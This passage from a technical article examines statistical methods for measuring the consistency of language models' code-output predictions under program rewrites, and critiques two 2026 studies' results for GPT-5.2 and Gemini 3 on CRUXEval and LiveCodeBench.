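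### Asking how sure the model is

Some researchers ask for the model's confidence as well as its prediction. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Open the Oyster*, tried three ways of doing this with six models. In the simplest, the model gave its answer and a confidence percentage together. In the second, they asked the model, in the same conversation, to imagine that its answer was wrong, consider possible reasons and give a new percentage. In the third, they showed the question and answer to a fresh copy of the model, as somebody else's work, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

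They scored the percentages partly by the Brier score, which is the average of (*c* − *p*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. These are the results for output prediction on CRUXEval:

| Model | Stated with the answer | After imagining the answer was wrong | Stated by a fresh copy |
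|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.257 | 0.194 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.317 | 0.260 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.420 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.555 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.477 | 0.352 | 0.427 |

Five of the six models had worse Brier scores when they stated confidence along with the answer than if they had said 50% every time. Prompting the models to imagine the answer was wrong improved the scores of four of the six and left the other two unchanged. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score is excellent, but this doesn't show that it can identify its own mistakes, because a model that is nearly always right can get a low (better) Brier score by always being confident.

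Wang and colleagues also report an "expected calibration error", which they calculate by averaging the gap between *c* and *p* for each answer. The usual measure of that name groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has an error of 0 on the usual measure but 0.42 on theirs. Stating 100% every time would improve its score on their measure to 0.30, but worsen its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

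The confidence a model states as a percentage can differ from its token probabilities. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that stated scores have a strong tendency to be overconfident and are only partly explained by token probabilities.

A consistency test can use confidence by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the same output for both programs. This works even when the model's answers differ. If the model answers 6 with 95% confidence for the original and 10 with 60% confidence for the variant, it assigns at most 40% to 6 for the variant, so its confidence in 6 has fallen by at least 55 percentage points.

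### Measures of consistency

Suppose a model makes one prediction for each of 100 originals and one for a variant of each. It gets 80 originals right and 80 variants right, but not the same 80:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | *R* = 70 | *L* = 10 (lost) |
| **Original wrong** | *G* = 10 (gained) | *W* = 10 |

Let *N* be the number of pairs, here 100, and let *S* be the number of pairs for which the model gives the same wrong answer twice. *S* can't exceed *W*. Suppose it is 4. The main measures are then:

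| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | (*G* − *L*) / *N* | 0 |
| Invariance failure | *L* / (*R* + *L*) | 12.5% |
| Correctness flips | (*L* + *G*) / *N* | 20% |
| Agreement rate | (*R* + *S*) / *N* | 74% |
| Every version right | *R* / *N* | 70% |

Accuracy hasn't changed, yet one in eight of the model's right answers has become wrong. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) tests models on hardware descriptions and reports a similar case in practice. Renaming raised accuracy by 10 points, but 19.5% of the model's previously right answers became wrong.

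The agreement rate is the only measure in the table that doesn't require the correct outputs, because it only counts pairs with matching predictions. It is lower than the 80% of pairs whose correctness didn't change, because six of those pairs contain two different wrong answers. It includes the four pairs with matching wrong answers, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that the predictions are correct.

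With several variants per program, the last measure becomes the share of programs for which the model gets every version right. If *c*<sub>*p*,*i*</sub> is 1 when the answer for version *i* of program *p* is right and 0 when it's wrong, and each program has versions 0 (the original) to *k*, this share is

(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*p*</sub> (*c*<sub>*p*,0</sub> × *c*<sub>*p*,1</sub> × … × *c*<sub>*p*,*k*</sub>),

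where *N* now counts programs. One wrong answer makes the whole product 0. Spiess and colleagues use the same kind of formula for altered inputs.

This share usually falls as the number of versions grows, so it's only comparable between studies that use the same number. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on each version and its errors are independent, it gets all ten versions of a program right 60% of the time. Real errors tend to fall on the same programs. In Spiess and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was right on 63% of altered inputs and got all ten right for 30% of programs. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every input, it would have got all ten right for only 1%.

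Researchers often test a difference between originals and variants with McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where correctness changed and asks whether losses and gains are equally likely. In its basic form, the statistic is

(*L* − *G*)² / (*L* + *G*).

In the example, the statistic is (10 − 10)² / 20 = 0. With 18 losses and 2 gains it would be 12.8, strong evidence that the rewrite hurts accuracy (*p* < 0.001), though the share of flips would still be 20%. With one loss and one gain it would be 0 again, although only 2% of answers flipped. McNemar's test detects only a net shift in accuracy, so a result of "no significant difference" is compatible with a model whose answers flip very often.

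### The repeat-ask baseline

Some answers would change even if nobody changed the program. Suppose a model has probability *q* of answering a program correctly each time, and we ask twice in separate conversations. It can be right and then wrong, with probability *q*(1 − *q*), or wrong and then right, with the same probability. The chance that its correctness flips is therefore

2*q*(1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.9 this is 18%. A study that found 18% flips after renaming might then have found nothing about renaming at all.

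The table above can be misleading because the same counts can arise whether or not the rewrite has any effect. Suppose the model always gets 60 of the 100 programs right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40, with or without the rewrite. On average, ten of those 40 will be right both times, ten lost, ten gained and ten wrong both times. Adding the 60 programs it always gets right gives exactly the table above, with an invariance failure of 12.5% and 20% of answers flipping, even though the rewrite has no effect. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same program, the same table means that the rewrite caused all 20 flips.

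We have to measure the baseline by asking about the identical program at least twice with the same settings, because we can't calculate it from overall accuracy. Putting the average accuracy of 80% into the formula gives 32%, but the true baseline in the first case is 20%, because 60 of the programs never flip. In general, applying the formula to average accuracy overstates the baseline by twice the variance of *q* between programs.

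*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of control. It compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent effect must be noise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for model evaluations, notes that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

**Subtracting it.** It's tempting to subtract the flips on repeated originals from the flips between originals and variants. But the variant has its own noise, so it needs its own repeat. If *q* is the chance of a right answer for the original and *q′* the chance for the variant, then:

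- Original and variant differ in correctness with probability *q*(1 − *q′*) + *q′*(1 − *q*).
- The average of the two repeat-ask baselines is *q*(1 − *q*) + *q′*(1 − *q′*).
- The first minus the second is (*q* − *q′*)².

The difference is zero exactly when the rewrite doesn't change the chance of a right answer. If *q* = 0.9 and *q′* = 0.7, the answers flip 34% of the time. The baselines are 18% and 42%, which average 30%, so the difference is 4 points, or (0.9 − 0.7)². Subtracting only the original's baseline would give 16 points. If the rewrite instead made the program easy, with *q′* = 1, the same subtraction would give minus 8 points, but an amount of inconsistency can't be negative.

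For a whole set of programs, the excess is the average flip rate minus the mean of the two average baselines. If 20% of pairs flip and the baselines are 12% and 14%, the excess is 20 − 13 = 7 points. This is the average squared change in the chance of a right answer, not the share of programs the rewrite affected. A typical change is therefore about 26 points (the square root of 0.07).

The same subtraction also works for how often the answers differ, whether or not they are correct. The excess disagreement is zero only if the model's answers have the same distribution for both programs. The model described earlier answers 6 in 70% of runs and 10 in the rest, for either program. Its answers to the two programs differ 42% of the time, but so do its answers to repeats of the same program, so the excess is zero.

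### Why keeping only the right answers exaggerates the loss

Many studies test variants only of programs that the model got right, because a rewrite can't make the model lose a correct answer it didn't give. This selection makes measured accuracy fall even when the rewrite has no effect. Suppose *q*, the chance of a correct answer, is 0.9 for each of 100 programs and their variants. On average, the model gets 90 originals right, and the researcher keeps those. It then gets 81 of their variants right, so accuracy seems to drop from 100% to 90%. The model would also get nine of the ten discarded programs' variants right, but the researcher doesn't test them.

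Some of the 90 right answers were lucky, and selecting only right answers favors the lucky ones. Invariance failure has the same flaw, because its denominator contains only originals the model answered correctly. Its own baseline is the share of those right answers that turn wrong when the model sees the identical original again, which is 10% with *q* = 0.9 throughout.

Asking the model about each original program a second time removes the bias. The first answer determines which programs to keep, and the second is compared with the answer for the variant. In this example, both would be right 90% of the time, so the fall would disappear. Requiring several right answers before keeping a program reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with 40 programs that the model gets right half the time, an average of five would pass three times in a row, and the model would then get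 the variants of two or three of those five wrong.

### Which programs and variants to count

When a rewrite applies to only some programs, dividing by the total number of programs caps the score, as in the earlier loop-unrolling example. The reported score is *s* × *a*, where *s* is the share of programs that the rewrite applies to and *a* is the share of those variants that the model gets right. One sign of this problem in a results table is that strong and weak models all seem to lose about the same proportion of their original score on a particular rewrite.

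Even when the variant accuracy is divided by the right number of programs, the original accuracy has to be computed on those same programs. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs contain a loop, and a model gets 70% of those right and 90% of the rest, so its accuracy on all the originals is 84%. If converting the loops changes nothing, it gets 70% of the variants right, which would look like a fall of 14 points when compared with the 84%. Aditi avoids this error for a rewrite that applied to 38 of 40 programs by recomputing the original accuracy on those 38.

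When a program has several variants, we must also choose how to combine their scores. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of answering correctly on each of two variants. It scores 96% if one correct answer is enough, 64% if both must be correct, and 80% if we average over the variants. Only the average can be fairly compared with a single answer for the original program. A best-of-two score can make a rewrite look helpful when it has no effect on accuracy or even lowers it.

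Orvalho and Kwiatkowska generated up to two variants per program for each of five rewrites, and counted the programs that a model got wrong in their original form but right in at least one rewritten form. For SemCoder, these were 36.5% of LiveCodeBench's programs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that changing the syntax can lead a model to correct predictions. That may be true, but up to ten variants also give the model up to ten more chances to be right. If a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and it has a 30% chance of getting a program right, it will succeed at least once in ten independent tries 97% of the time. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask about each unchanged original just as many times.

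The same problem arises in reverse when a researcher searches for any variant that a model gets wrong. If the model has an independent 95% chance of being right on each of ten variants, it will fail at least one for about 40% of programs.

### Margins of error

A model's results on five variants of one program are not independent, because if the program is difficult, the model may fail on all five. Statisticians call a group of related results like this a cluster, and treating its members as independent makes the calculated margin of error too small. Miller found that accounting for clusters roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

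For a change in accuracy, score each pair *d* = 1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. For each program, add up the differences between its scores and the overall average, and call the total *D*. With *n* pairs in all, Miller's formula for the standard error comes to

√(Σ *D*²) / *n*,

where the sum runs over programs, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times this.

In the example of 100 programs with one variant each, 10 losses and 10 gains, *D* is 1 or −1 for 20 programs and 0 for the other 80. The standard error is √20 / 100, or about 4.5 points, so the change in accuracy is 0 ± 9 points. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two accuracies as if they came from unrelated programs would give ± 11 points.

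Suppose the 100 pairs came from 20 programs with five variants each, and that within each program the variants all gained, all lost or all stayed the same. Two programs account for the losses and two for the gains, each with a *D* of 5 or −5. The margin is then ± 20 points, more than twice as wide, although the counts in the table are the same. In LiveCodeBench, the natural cluster is the contest problem, since most problems supply several samples.

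The other measures are ratios or products, for which a bootstrap is easier. You draw programs at random with replacement until you have as many as you started with, keeping all the variants and repeat asks of each program together, and recompute the measure. Aditi does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

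The interval for the excess of invariance failure over the repeat-ask baseline, with the subtraction redone in every resample, shows whether a rewrite matters. An interval for invariance failure alone is not evidence of this even if it excludes zero, because invariance failure can't be negative and ordinary noise makes it positive.

Asking about each program more than once also makes accuracy estimates more precise, but with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from easy to hard, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of programs halves the variance even if each is asked about only once.

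## How consistent GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are, and how to read the figures

Two studies from 2026 tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on rewritten programs, and their results differ on which model is more consistent. When Spiess and colleagues renamed the identifiers in CRUXEval programs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 23 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by less than one. In the current version of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's paper, renaming on the same benchmark raised GPT-5.2's score by one point and lowered Gemini 3's by more than ten. They also report that both models lost about 70 points on LiveCodeBench after loop unrolling.

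| Study | Benchmark | Rewrite | GPT-5.2 (points) | Gemini 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiess and colleagues | CRUXEval | Restructuring | −22.8 | −3.5 |
| Spiess and colleagues | CRUXEval | Renaming | −23.5 | −0.9 |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | CRUXEval | Renaming | +1.0 | −10.5 |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | LiveCodeBench | Loop unrolling | −68.1 | −70.4 |

The largest falls in this table are the least reliable. GPT-5.2's 23-point falls start from a score that doesn't fit the rest of its results, and the 70-point falls are probably that large because programs that nobody could unroll were counted as failures.

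### GPT-5.2's 99% doesn't fit its other scores

Spiess and colleagues gave 14 models the standard CRUXEval prompt. They left GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro at their default settings, reasoning that developers often do the same. They tested renaming by replacing every identifier in a program. They tested restructuring with four rewrites (swapping operands, swapping branches, converting between `for` and `while` loops, and inserting dead code) and reported one combined score for the four.

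They also altered the inputs, and separately tried a prompt that asked the model to track types and report exceptions. That gives six scores per model:

| Change from the standard test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Code restructured | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Names replaced | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Inputs altered | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
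| Prompt changed | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| Inputs and prompt changed | 76.0% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

(The last three rows cover only the 684 programs for which the researchers could make ten altered inputs. With nothing changed, GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% on those programs.)

Spiess and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 is brittle because it is near-perfect on the benchmark but much worse once anything changes. But in the "prompt changed" row, the programs and inputs are the originals and only the instructions and worked examples differ, yet GPT-5.2 still went from 678 right answers out of 684 to 521. GPT-5.2 therefore has one score of 99% and five between 76% and 80%, including one on the unaltered benchmark. Perhaps the 99% is the anomaly, and GPT-5.2 normally scores in the high 70s under these conditions.

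### Default settings gave the models different amounts of reasoning

GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none". GPT-5 Nano was released with the original GPT-5 family, whose default is "medium" according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Models older than GPT-5.1, including GPT-5 Nano, don't accept "none", according to Microsoft's developer documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives Gemini 3's default as "high", the top of the range. At default settings, then, GPT-5.2 answered with no hidden reasoning, while the other two models could work through each program first.

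The standard CRUXEval prompt also discourages visible working, because it tells the model not to output any extra information. For GPT-5.2 at "none", OpenAI advises developers to do nearly the opposite and encourage the model to think or outline its steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced the "none" setting with GPT-5.1, describing it as ideal where speed matters and recommending "low" or "medium" for more complex tasks.

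This difference could easily explain why GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, beat a flagship by 17 points on altered inputs. In the tests by Lam and colleagues, writing out steps alone raised GPT-4o's score by 23 points, from 69% when it answered directly. One would expect a somewhat stronger model than GPT-4o to score roughly 76% to 80% when answering directly, but not 99%.

Spiess and colleagues suggest another possible reason for GPT-5 Nano's lead. They think it is a quantized version of GPT-5, with weights stored at lower precision, and possibly a distilled one, trained to imitate the larger model. Some earlier work found that quantization makes models less prone to overfitting, which might make GPT-5 Nano less sensitive to small changes. Spiess and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have no evidence about how OpenAI built the model. The effort settings are documented, and their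 role is easy to test by running GPT-5.2 at "medium" and GPT-5 Nano at "minimal", its lowest setting. GPT-5.2 should be more consistent if reasoning effort explains the lead, while GPT-5 Nano should remain more consistent if quantization does.

### Memorised answers or a different run

Reasoning effort explains why GPT-5.2 scored below the other two models in five rows of the table, but not how it matched Gemini 3 Pro in the remaining row.

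The most obvious possible explanation is memorisation, since CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench were published with answers in January and March 2024. According to OpenAI's reference pages, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5 nano*, GPT-5.2's training data runs to 31 August 2025 and GPT-5 Nano's to 31 May 2024. Google gives January 2025 for Gemini 3. All three models could therefore have seen both benchmarks, though a late cutoff doesn't show that they did. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro don't depend on remembered answers to CRUXEval, because they did just as well on altered inputs, whose outputs aren't in the benchmark. GPT-5.2 did 20 points worse on the altered inputs, as would be expected if it had memorised the published answers.

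The altered inputs themselves are also unlikely to be the cause. Spiess and colleagues warn that their method may produce longer inputs, which could be harder. But the 11 open models lost only 1.1 points on average, and four of the 14 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did slightly better on the altered inputs than on the originals.

Memorisation does not easily explain why GPT-5.2's accuracy falls when the prompt changes. Suppose that GPT-5.2 can work out 76% of the original items without memorised answers. To reach 99%, it would have to remember the answers to about 96% of the rest, then lose nearly all of that benefit under the new prompt, even though the program and input are the same. This is possible if, for example, the training data contained the benchmark's items inside the standard prompt, so that only the exact wording triggers recall, but that is a lot to assume. The false exceptions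 that GPT-5.2 predicted under the new prompt explain only a small part of the loss.

Another possibility is that the run on the original benchmark used different settings from the others. If GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering only in that run, that would explain why it scored about 99% there, like Gemini 3 Pro, and about 76% to 80% in the others. This would mean that Spiess and colleagues made a mistake in the experiment or changed how they accessed the model, and they mention neither. But two small signs suggest that the paper combines results from separate runs.

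GPT-5.2's reported accuracy on the original programs, 99.24%, isn't possible if all 800 CRUXEval programs were counted. With 794 right answers it would have 99.25%, and with 793 it would have 99.13%. The other two proprietary models' scores on the originals don't fit a total of 800 either, though those of all 11 open models do, after rounding. Some programs are probably missing from the proprietary models' results, perhaps because requests failed. GPT-5.2's score on the renamed programs, 75.75%, is exactly 606 out of 800. The missing programs can't account for the gap between its two scores, though. GPT-5.2 made six errors on the 684-program subset, and six errors in total would give 99.24% if 785 to 794 programs were present. Even if it had failed all the missing ones, it would still have scored above 97%.

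Spiess and colleagues discuss a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model that isn't in their table and scored 76.75% on the original programs. Their text also gives different numbers from the table for the 8-billion-parameter version. They describe a "surprisingly narrow performance gap" between the 14-billion-parameter model and GPT-5.2, but the gap on the original programs is 22 points. They may have meant the rewritten programs, where GPT-5.2 scored about 76%, or they may have written the sentence when GPT-5.2's score on the originals was also in the 70s.

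A different run looks more likely than near-total memorisation, but neither sign is strong evidence. Rerunning the test would give much better evidence. OpenAI lists a fixed version of the model dated 11 December 2025, at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Assuming about 400 tokens of prompt and 40 of answer per program, one run of direct answers to all 800 originals costs about a dollar. A useful test would compare the standard prompt at "none" and at "medium", asking about each program several times. A score of about 76% at "none" would show that the published 99% came from something other than the default setting. If the score is 99% again, the next step is to try new, unpublished programs written the same way as CRUXEval's.

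### What the scores imply about consistency

Spiess and colleagues report accuracy, not how often a model's answers for the original and renamed programs agree. But when a model gets nearly every original right, its accuracy on the renamed copies almost determines this agreement rate. If the published scores are correct, the rate must be 75–77% for GPT-5.2, 91–97% for GPT-5 Nano, and 98–99% for Gemini 3 Pro.

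For GPT-5.2, this depends entirely on whether the 99% accuracy on the original programs is correct. If the real figure is 76%, close to its accuracy on the renamed copies, then renaming has almost no net effect, and the agreement rate could be anywhere from 52% to nearly 100%. It would be 52% if the model never got both versions of a program wrong, and nearly 100% if it made the same mistakes on both. To tell these cases apart, we would need the individual answers. A fair comparison would also need to measure how often the model gives the same answer when asked about the same program twice, which the paper doesn't report.

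The results for the other 13 models don't have this problem. All of them did worse after renaming, but only by 2.8 points on average. Gemini 3 Pro's loss of 0.9 points isn't statistically significant, while GPT-5 Nano's loss of 3.3 points is (*p* < 0.001). The replacement names were common words from real projects, so the test measures the loss of helpful names more than the effect of strange ones.

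Eleven of the 14 models scored lower on the restructured programs than on the originals. GPT-5 Nano and two code-reasoning models from Nvidia lost 9 to 11 points each. These drops may partly reflect which programs each rewrite applies to. Loop conversion, for example, only applies to programs with loops, and models generally do worse on runs with many decisions inside loops. If programs with loops and branches contribute more variants to the combined score, the restructured set would be harder than the original benchmark even if rewriting had no effect.

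GPT-5.2 got at least one of the ten altered inputs wrong for 44% of programs, and on those programs it got an average of 4.6 wrong. So for the other 56% of programs it seems able to compute the output reliably without writing out its working, but on the harder ones it is right only about half the time. It could easily, by chance, give a different answer for a renamed copy of one of those harder programs.

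The researchers collected 834 inputs that make a program crash or never finish. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 rarely predicted the failure. It identified 5% of the 358 type errors, but 83% of the 54 errors caused by a missing dictionary key. When the prompt allowed exceptions and asked for types, it scored 81%, a little above its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't seem to be especially weak at predicting exceptions.

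### Retries and expert readers in the other study

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska wanted to know whether right answers come with sound reasoning, and their design suits that question better than measuring consistency. Experts read the models' explanations for LiveCodeBench's original programs and sorted the right answers by whether the reasoning was sound at the first attempt, sound after feedback, or flawed. They didn't do this for CRUXEval because it was too much work.

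Checking the reasoning as well as the answer makes a big difference for weaker models. In the first version of the paper (2025), which covered six open models with at most 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder was right on 62% of the programs, and right with sound reasoning on 54%. For Llama 3.2, the figures were 41% and 16%. The current version adds Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and the last two have the best results for both accuracy and reasoning.

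Some of the experts' judgements look generous. In one printed example, the task is to count the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. The correct answer is 7. Llama 3.2's first answer was 8. After feedback it changed its answer to 7, but its explanation listed only six numbers, 1 and 2 in the first range and 5, 6, 7 and 8 in the second. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska still classify the reasoning as sound. They also classify as sound an example in which SemCoder first misdescribes the function's purpose but then traces the function correctly. Tracing matters more than the description, but another reader could have decided differently.

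The consistency tests allowed the same retries as the rest of the study (up to about five attempts per program), which may explain why renaming barely affected GPT-5.2. On its first attempt, the model tends to answer directly and then write an explanation, which it can read before its second attempt. In the example where GPT-5.2 answered 80 for the largest product of a group of numbers, it then listed the products, and after feedback it gave the right answer, 20. On a retry, GPT-5.2 therefore has the written working that it lacked in the tests by Spiess and colleagues.

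The gain of one point after renaming, or eight programs out of 800, also means little by itself. On McNemar's test, a net gain of eight is significant only if fewer than 17 programs changed between right and wrong, which is unlikely for a model that needs several attempts on some programs. The variants may have had an advantage too. The current version counts distinct programs, and if one correct variant is enough for a program to count, a program with two variants had twice as many chances as the original.

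### The 70-point falls after loop unrolling

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that the top proprietary models remain fragile, citing falls of up to 70%. These come from LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5.2 lost 68.1 points after unrolling and Gemini 3 lost 70.4, leaving both near 30%.

In the first version of the paper, no rewrite changed any model's accuracy by more than about 8 points on either benchmark, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska described accuracy as relatively stable. The headline variation of up to 37% in that version came from counting programs that a model got right in any form, original or rewritten. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 60% on unrolled LiveCodeBench programs in the first version and 18.4% in the current one. If anything, its score should have risen, because the time limit increased from 90 seconds to five minutes.

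The most likely explanation is that the denominator changed. Suppose the researchers could unroll only about 30% of the programs. If they divided the number of right answers by the number of unrolled programs in the first version, but by all 479 programs in the current one, every score would shrink to about 30% of its old value. Three patterns in the results support this explanation.

- **All six models from the first version shrank by about the same factor.** The new score is between 0.28 and 0.34 times the old one in every case (for Qwen2.5-Coder, 18.4 / 60 = 0.31). If the new unrolled programs were simply harder, strong models should have kept more of their accuracy than weak ones.
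- **GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 stop at the same level.** Both were close to 100% on the originals. If they also got nearly every unrolled program right, then dividing by all the programs would leave them at about 30%, and it did.
- **Unrolling rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.** The first version lists how many programs each model failed in the original form but got right after each rewrite. For Qwen2.5-Coder on LiveCodeBench, renaming added 20.9% of the programs and unrolling added 5.6%. Unrolling added the fewest of the five rewrites for all six models, on both benchmarks. Yet the models weren't especially bad at unrolled programs, since Qwen2.5-Coder scored 60% on them and 62% on the originals. A shortage of unrolled programs would explain both facts.

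Unsurprisingly, many programs can't be unrolled. Some LiveCodeBench solutions have no loop statement, such as a one-line acronym checker that uses a list comprehension. In others, the simple method of stopping the loop early and adding a copy of its body afterward gives the wrong result. For example, the function `minPossibleSum` starts with `i` at 1 and a set `arr` containing only 1, and it loops until `arr` has `n` elements. Each pass raises `i` by one and adds the new value to `arr` unless `arr` already contains `target - i`. Because some passes add nothing, adding the last element can take more than one pass. With `n=2` and `target=3`, the original returns 4. If we change the loop condition to `len(arr) < n - 1` and put one guarded copy of the body after the loop, the function returns 1. An equivalence check on that input would reject this variant, so the program would have no unrolled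 version.

This is an inference from published scores, and counting the unrolled programs would confirm or refute it. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska promised in the first version of their paper to release their code and data, which would make the count easy. If the inference is correct, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 got roughly 90% or more of the unrolled programs right, and the 70-point falls are not evidence of fragility.

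### Gemini 3 after renaming

The same explanation doesn't work for renaming. Gemini 3 started close to 100% on LiveCodeBench but scored 68.1% on the renamed programs. The tool can rename local variables, parameters and functions, so nearly every program has something to rename, and dividing by all the programs should make almost no difference.

Two studies report very different scores for Gemini 3 on the original CRUXEval programs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report 76.8%, even though only their study allowed retries, while Spiess and colleagues report 99.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. This 22-point difference is about twice the 10.5 points that Gemini 3 lost after renaming, so how Orvalho and Kwiatkowska ran or scored the model probably affected its results more than the renaming did.

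The test settings could have hurt Gemini 3's results. The model reasons at length by default and may have run out of time. In the first version, most models could write at most 1,024 tokens, which would hurt Gemini 3 if the same limit applied and hidden reasoning counted towards it. OpenAI warns that its own reasoning models can reach such a limit before producing any visible answer, and it recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. The first version also set the temperature to 0.1 for most models, while Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0 because lower values can cause looping or worse reasoning. It's unclear whether any of these settings applied to Gemini 3. Any explanation based on them would also have to account for why the model did so well on LiveCodeBench's original programs, which tend to be longer.

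A difference in scoring could affect CRUXEval more than LiveCodeBench. Many of CRUXEval's outputs are strings, lists or dictionaries, which a model can write correctly in several ways, such as with single or double quotation marks. A script that compares text exactly would mark some right answers wrong, though less often on LiveCodeBench problems whose answer is a number or a truth value. But this wouldn't explain the fall after renaming, since renaming doesn't change the output.

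Memorisation might explain why renaming affected Gemini 3 more on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval. After renaming, it scored 68% on LiveCodeBench and about 66% on CRUXEval. Perhaps these scores reflect its real ability to trace code under this study's settings, and it did better on the original LiveCodeBench programs because it recognised well-known LeetCode problems from names such as `minPossibleSum`. CRUXEval's functions are all called `f`, so renaming would remove less there. Memorisation would also fit the high scores on unrolled programs, which kept their names. However, the settings would then have lowered Gemini 3's score on renamed CRUXEval programs by about 30 points, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 98% on such programs in the tests by Spiess and colleagues.

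Reading the responses would quickly narrow down the cause. If most of the new failures after renaming are missing or unreadable answers, the cause is the time limit, token limit or parser. If they are complete traces that end in the wrong value, renaming really does make the programs harder for Gemini 3. The kind of replacement name could also matter, since Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used random strings and Spiess and colleagues used ordinary words.

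For now, the result from Spiess and colleagues is the better guide to Gemini 3's consistency under renaming. They scored only the first response to each program and compared outputs as Python values. Gemini 3 Pro scored similarly under all six of their conditions, which is evidence that it is highly consistent on short Python functions when it reasons before answering. They didn't test LiveCodeBench, so the result doesn't extend to it.

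### Which models these figures cover

The newest models in either study are Gemini 3 (November 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). GPT-5 Nano dates from August 2025, and most of the open models are older. Neither study includes any Claude model, Gemini 4 or the GPT-6 series, so the studies' scores don't measure current frontier models.

GPT-5.2's results are especially hard to apply to newer models because GPT-5.2 probably answered without reasoning. According to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept "none" as a reasoning effort, so developers who use their defaults won't get the setting that GPT-5.2 probably used. Several other recent OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, default to "medium".

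Repeating the Gemini 3 Pro test exactly may also be difficult, because Google's guide now lists Gemini 3.1 Pro in its place. That model doesn't support the "minimal" thinking level, and even on models that do, Google doesn't guarantee that "minimal" turns thinking off. Researchers comparing direct answers across companies would have to use models that still allow them, or compare each model at several effort levels and report the setting with each score.

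## Which changes to a program alter the prediction

CODECRASH offers the most direct comparison between kinds of change, because Lam and colleagues gave the same models the same 1,279 questions, drawn from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, under each one. The 17 models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. With direct answers, average accuracy changed as follows:

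| Change | CRUXEval (points) | LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| Rewritten conditions | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Dead and repeated code | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| All three combined | −13.2 | −15.5 |
| Misleading comments | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| Misleading print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| Incorrect hints | −7.1 | −17.8 |

Renaming, rewriting conditions and adding irrelevant code can hide useful information, but they don't add false information as misleading comments, print statements and hints do. A model that does worse after renaming was probably relying on helpful clues in the original names, while a model that follows a false comment has given the comment more weight than the code.

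These are net changes in accuracy, so more predictions may have flipped than the table suggests.

Rewriting the conditions hurt performance the least. One template turns `if n % 2 == 0:` into `if (lambda: n % 2 == 0)():`, which wraps the test in a function and calls it immediately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on LiveCodeBench even rose by a point. Unfamiliar syntax seems to do little harm when the names stay the same and the program gets barely longer.

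### Names, and what models guess from them

Renaming lowered performance more than three times as much on LiveCodeBench as on CRUXEval. Most of the difference probably comes from function names, which describe the task in LiveCodeBench but not in CRUXEval. LiveCodeBench's variable names carry little information even before renaming. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) found that the median variable name is about two characters long.

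Lam and colleagues use a LiveCodeBench program called `minimumCost` as an example. It takes a string of 0s and 1s and loops over the positions `i`, starting at the second character (`i = 1`). Wherever a character differs from the one before it, the program adds the smaller of `i` and the string's length minus `i` to a total, which it returns after the loop.

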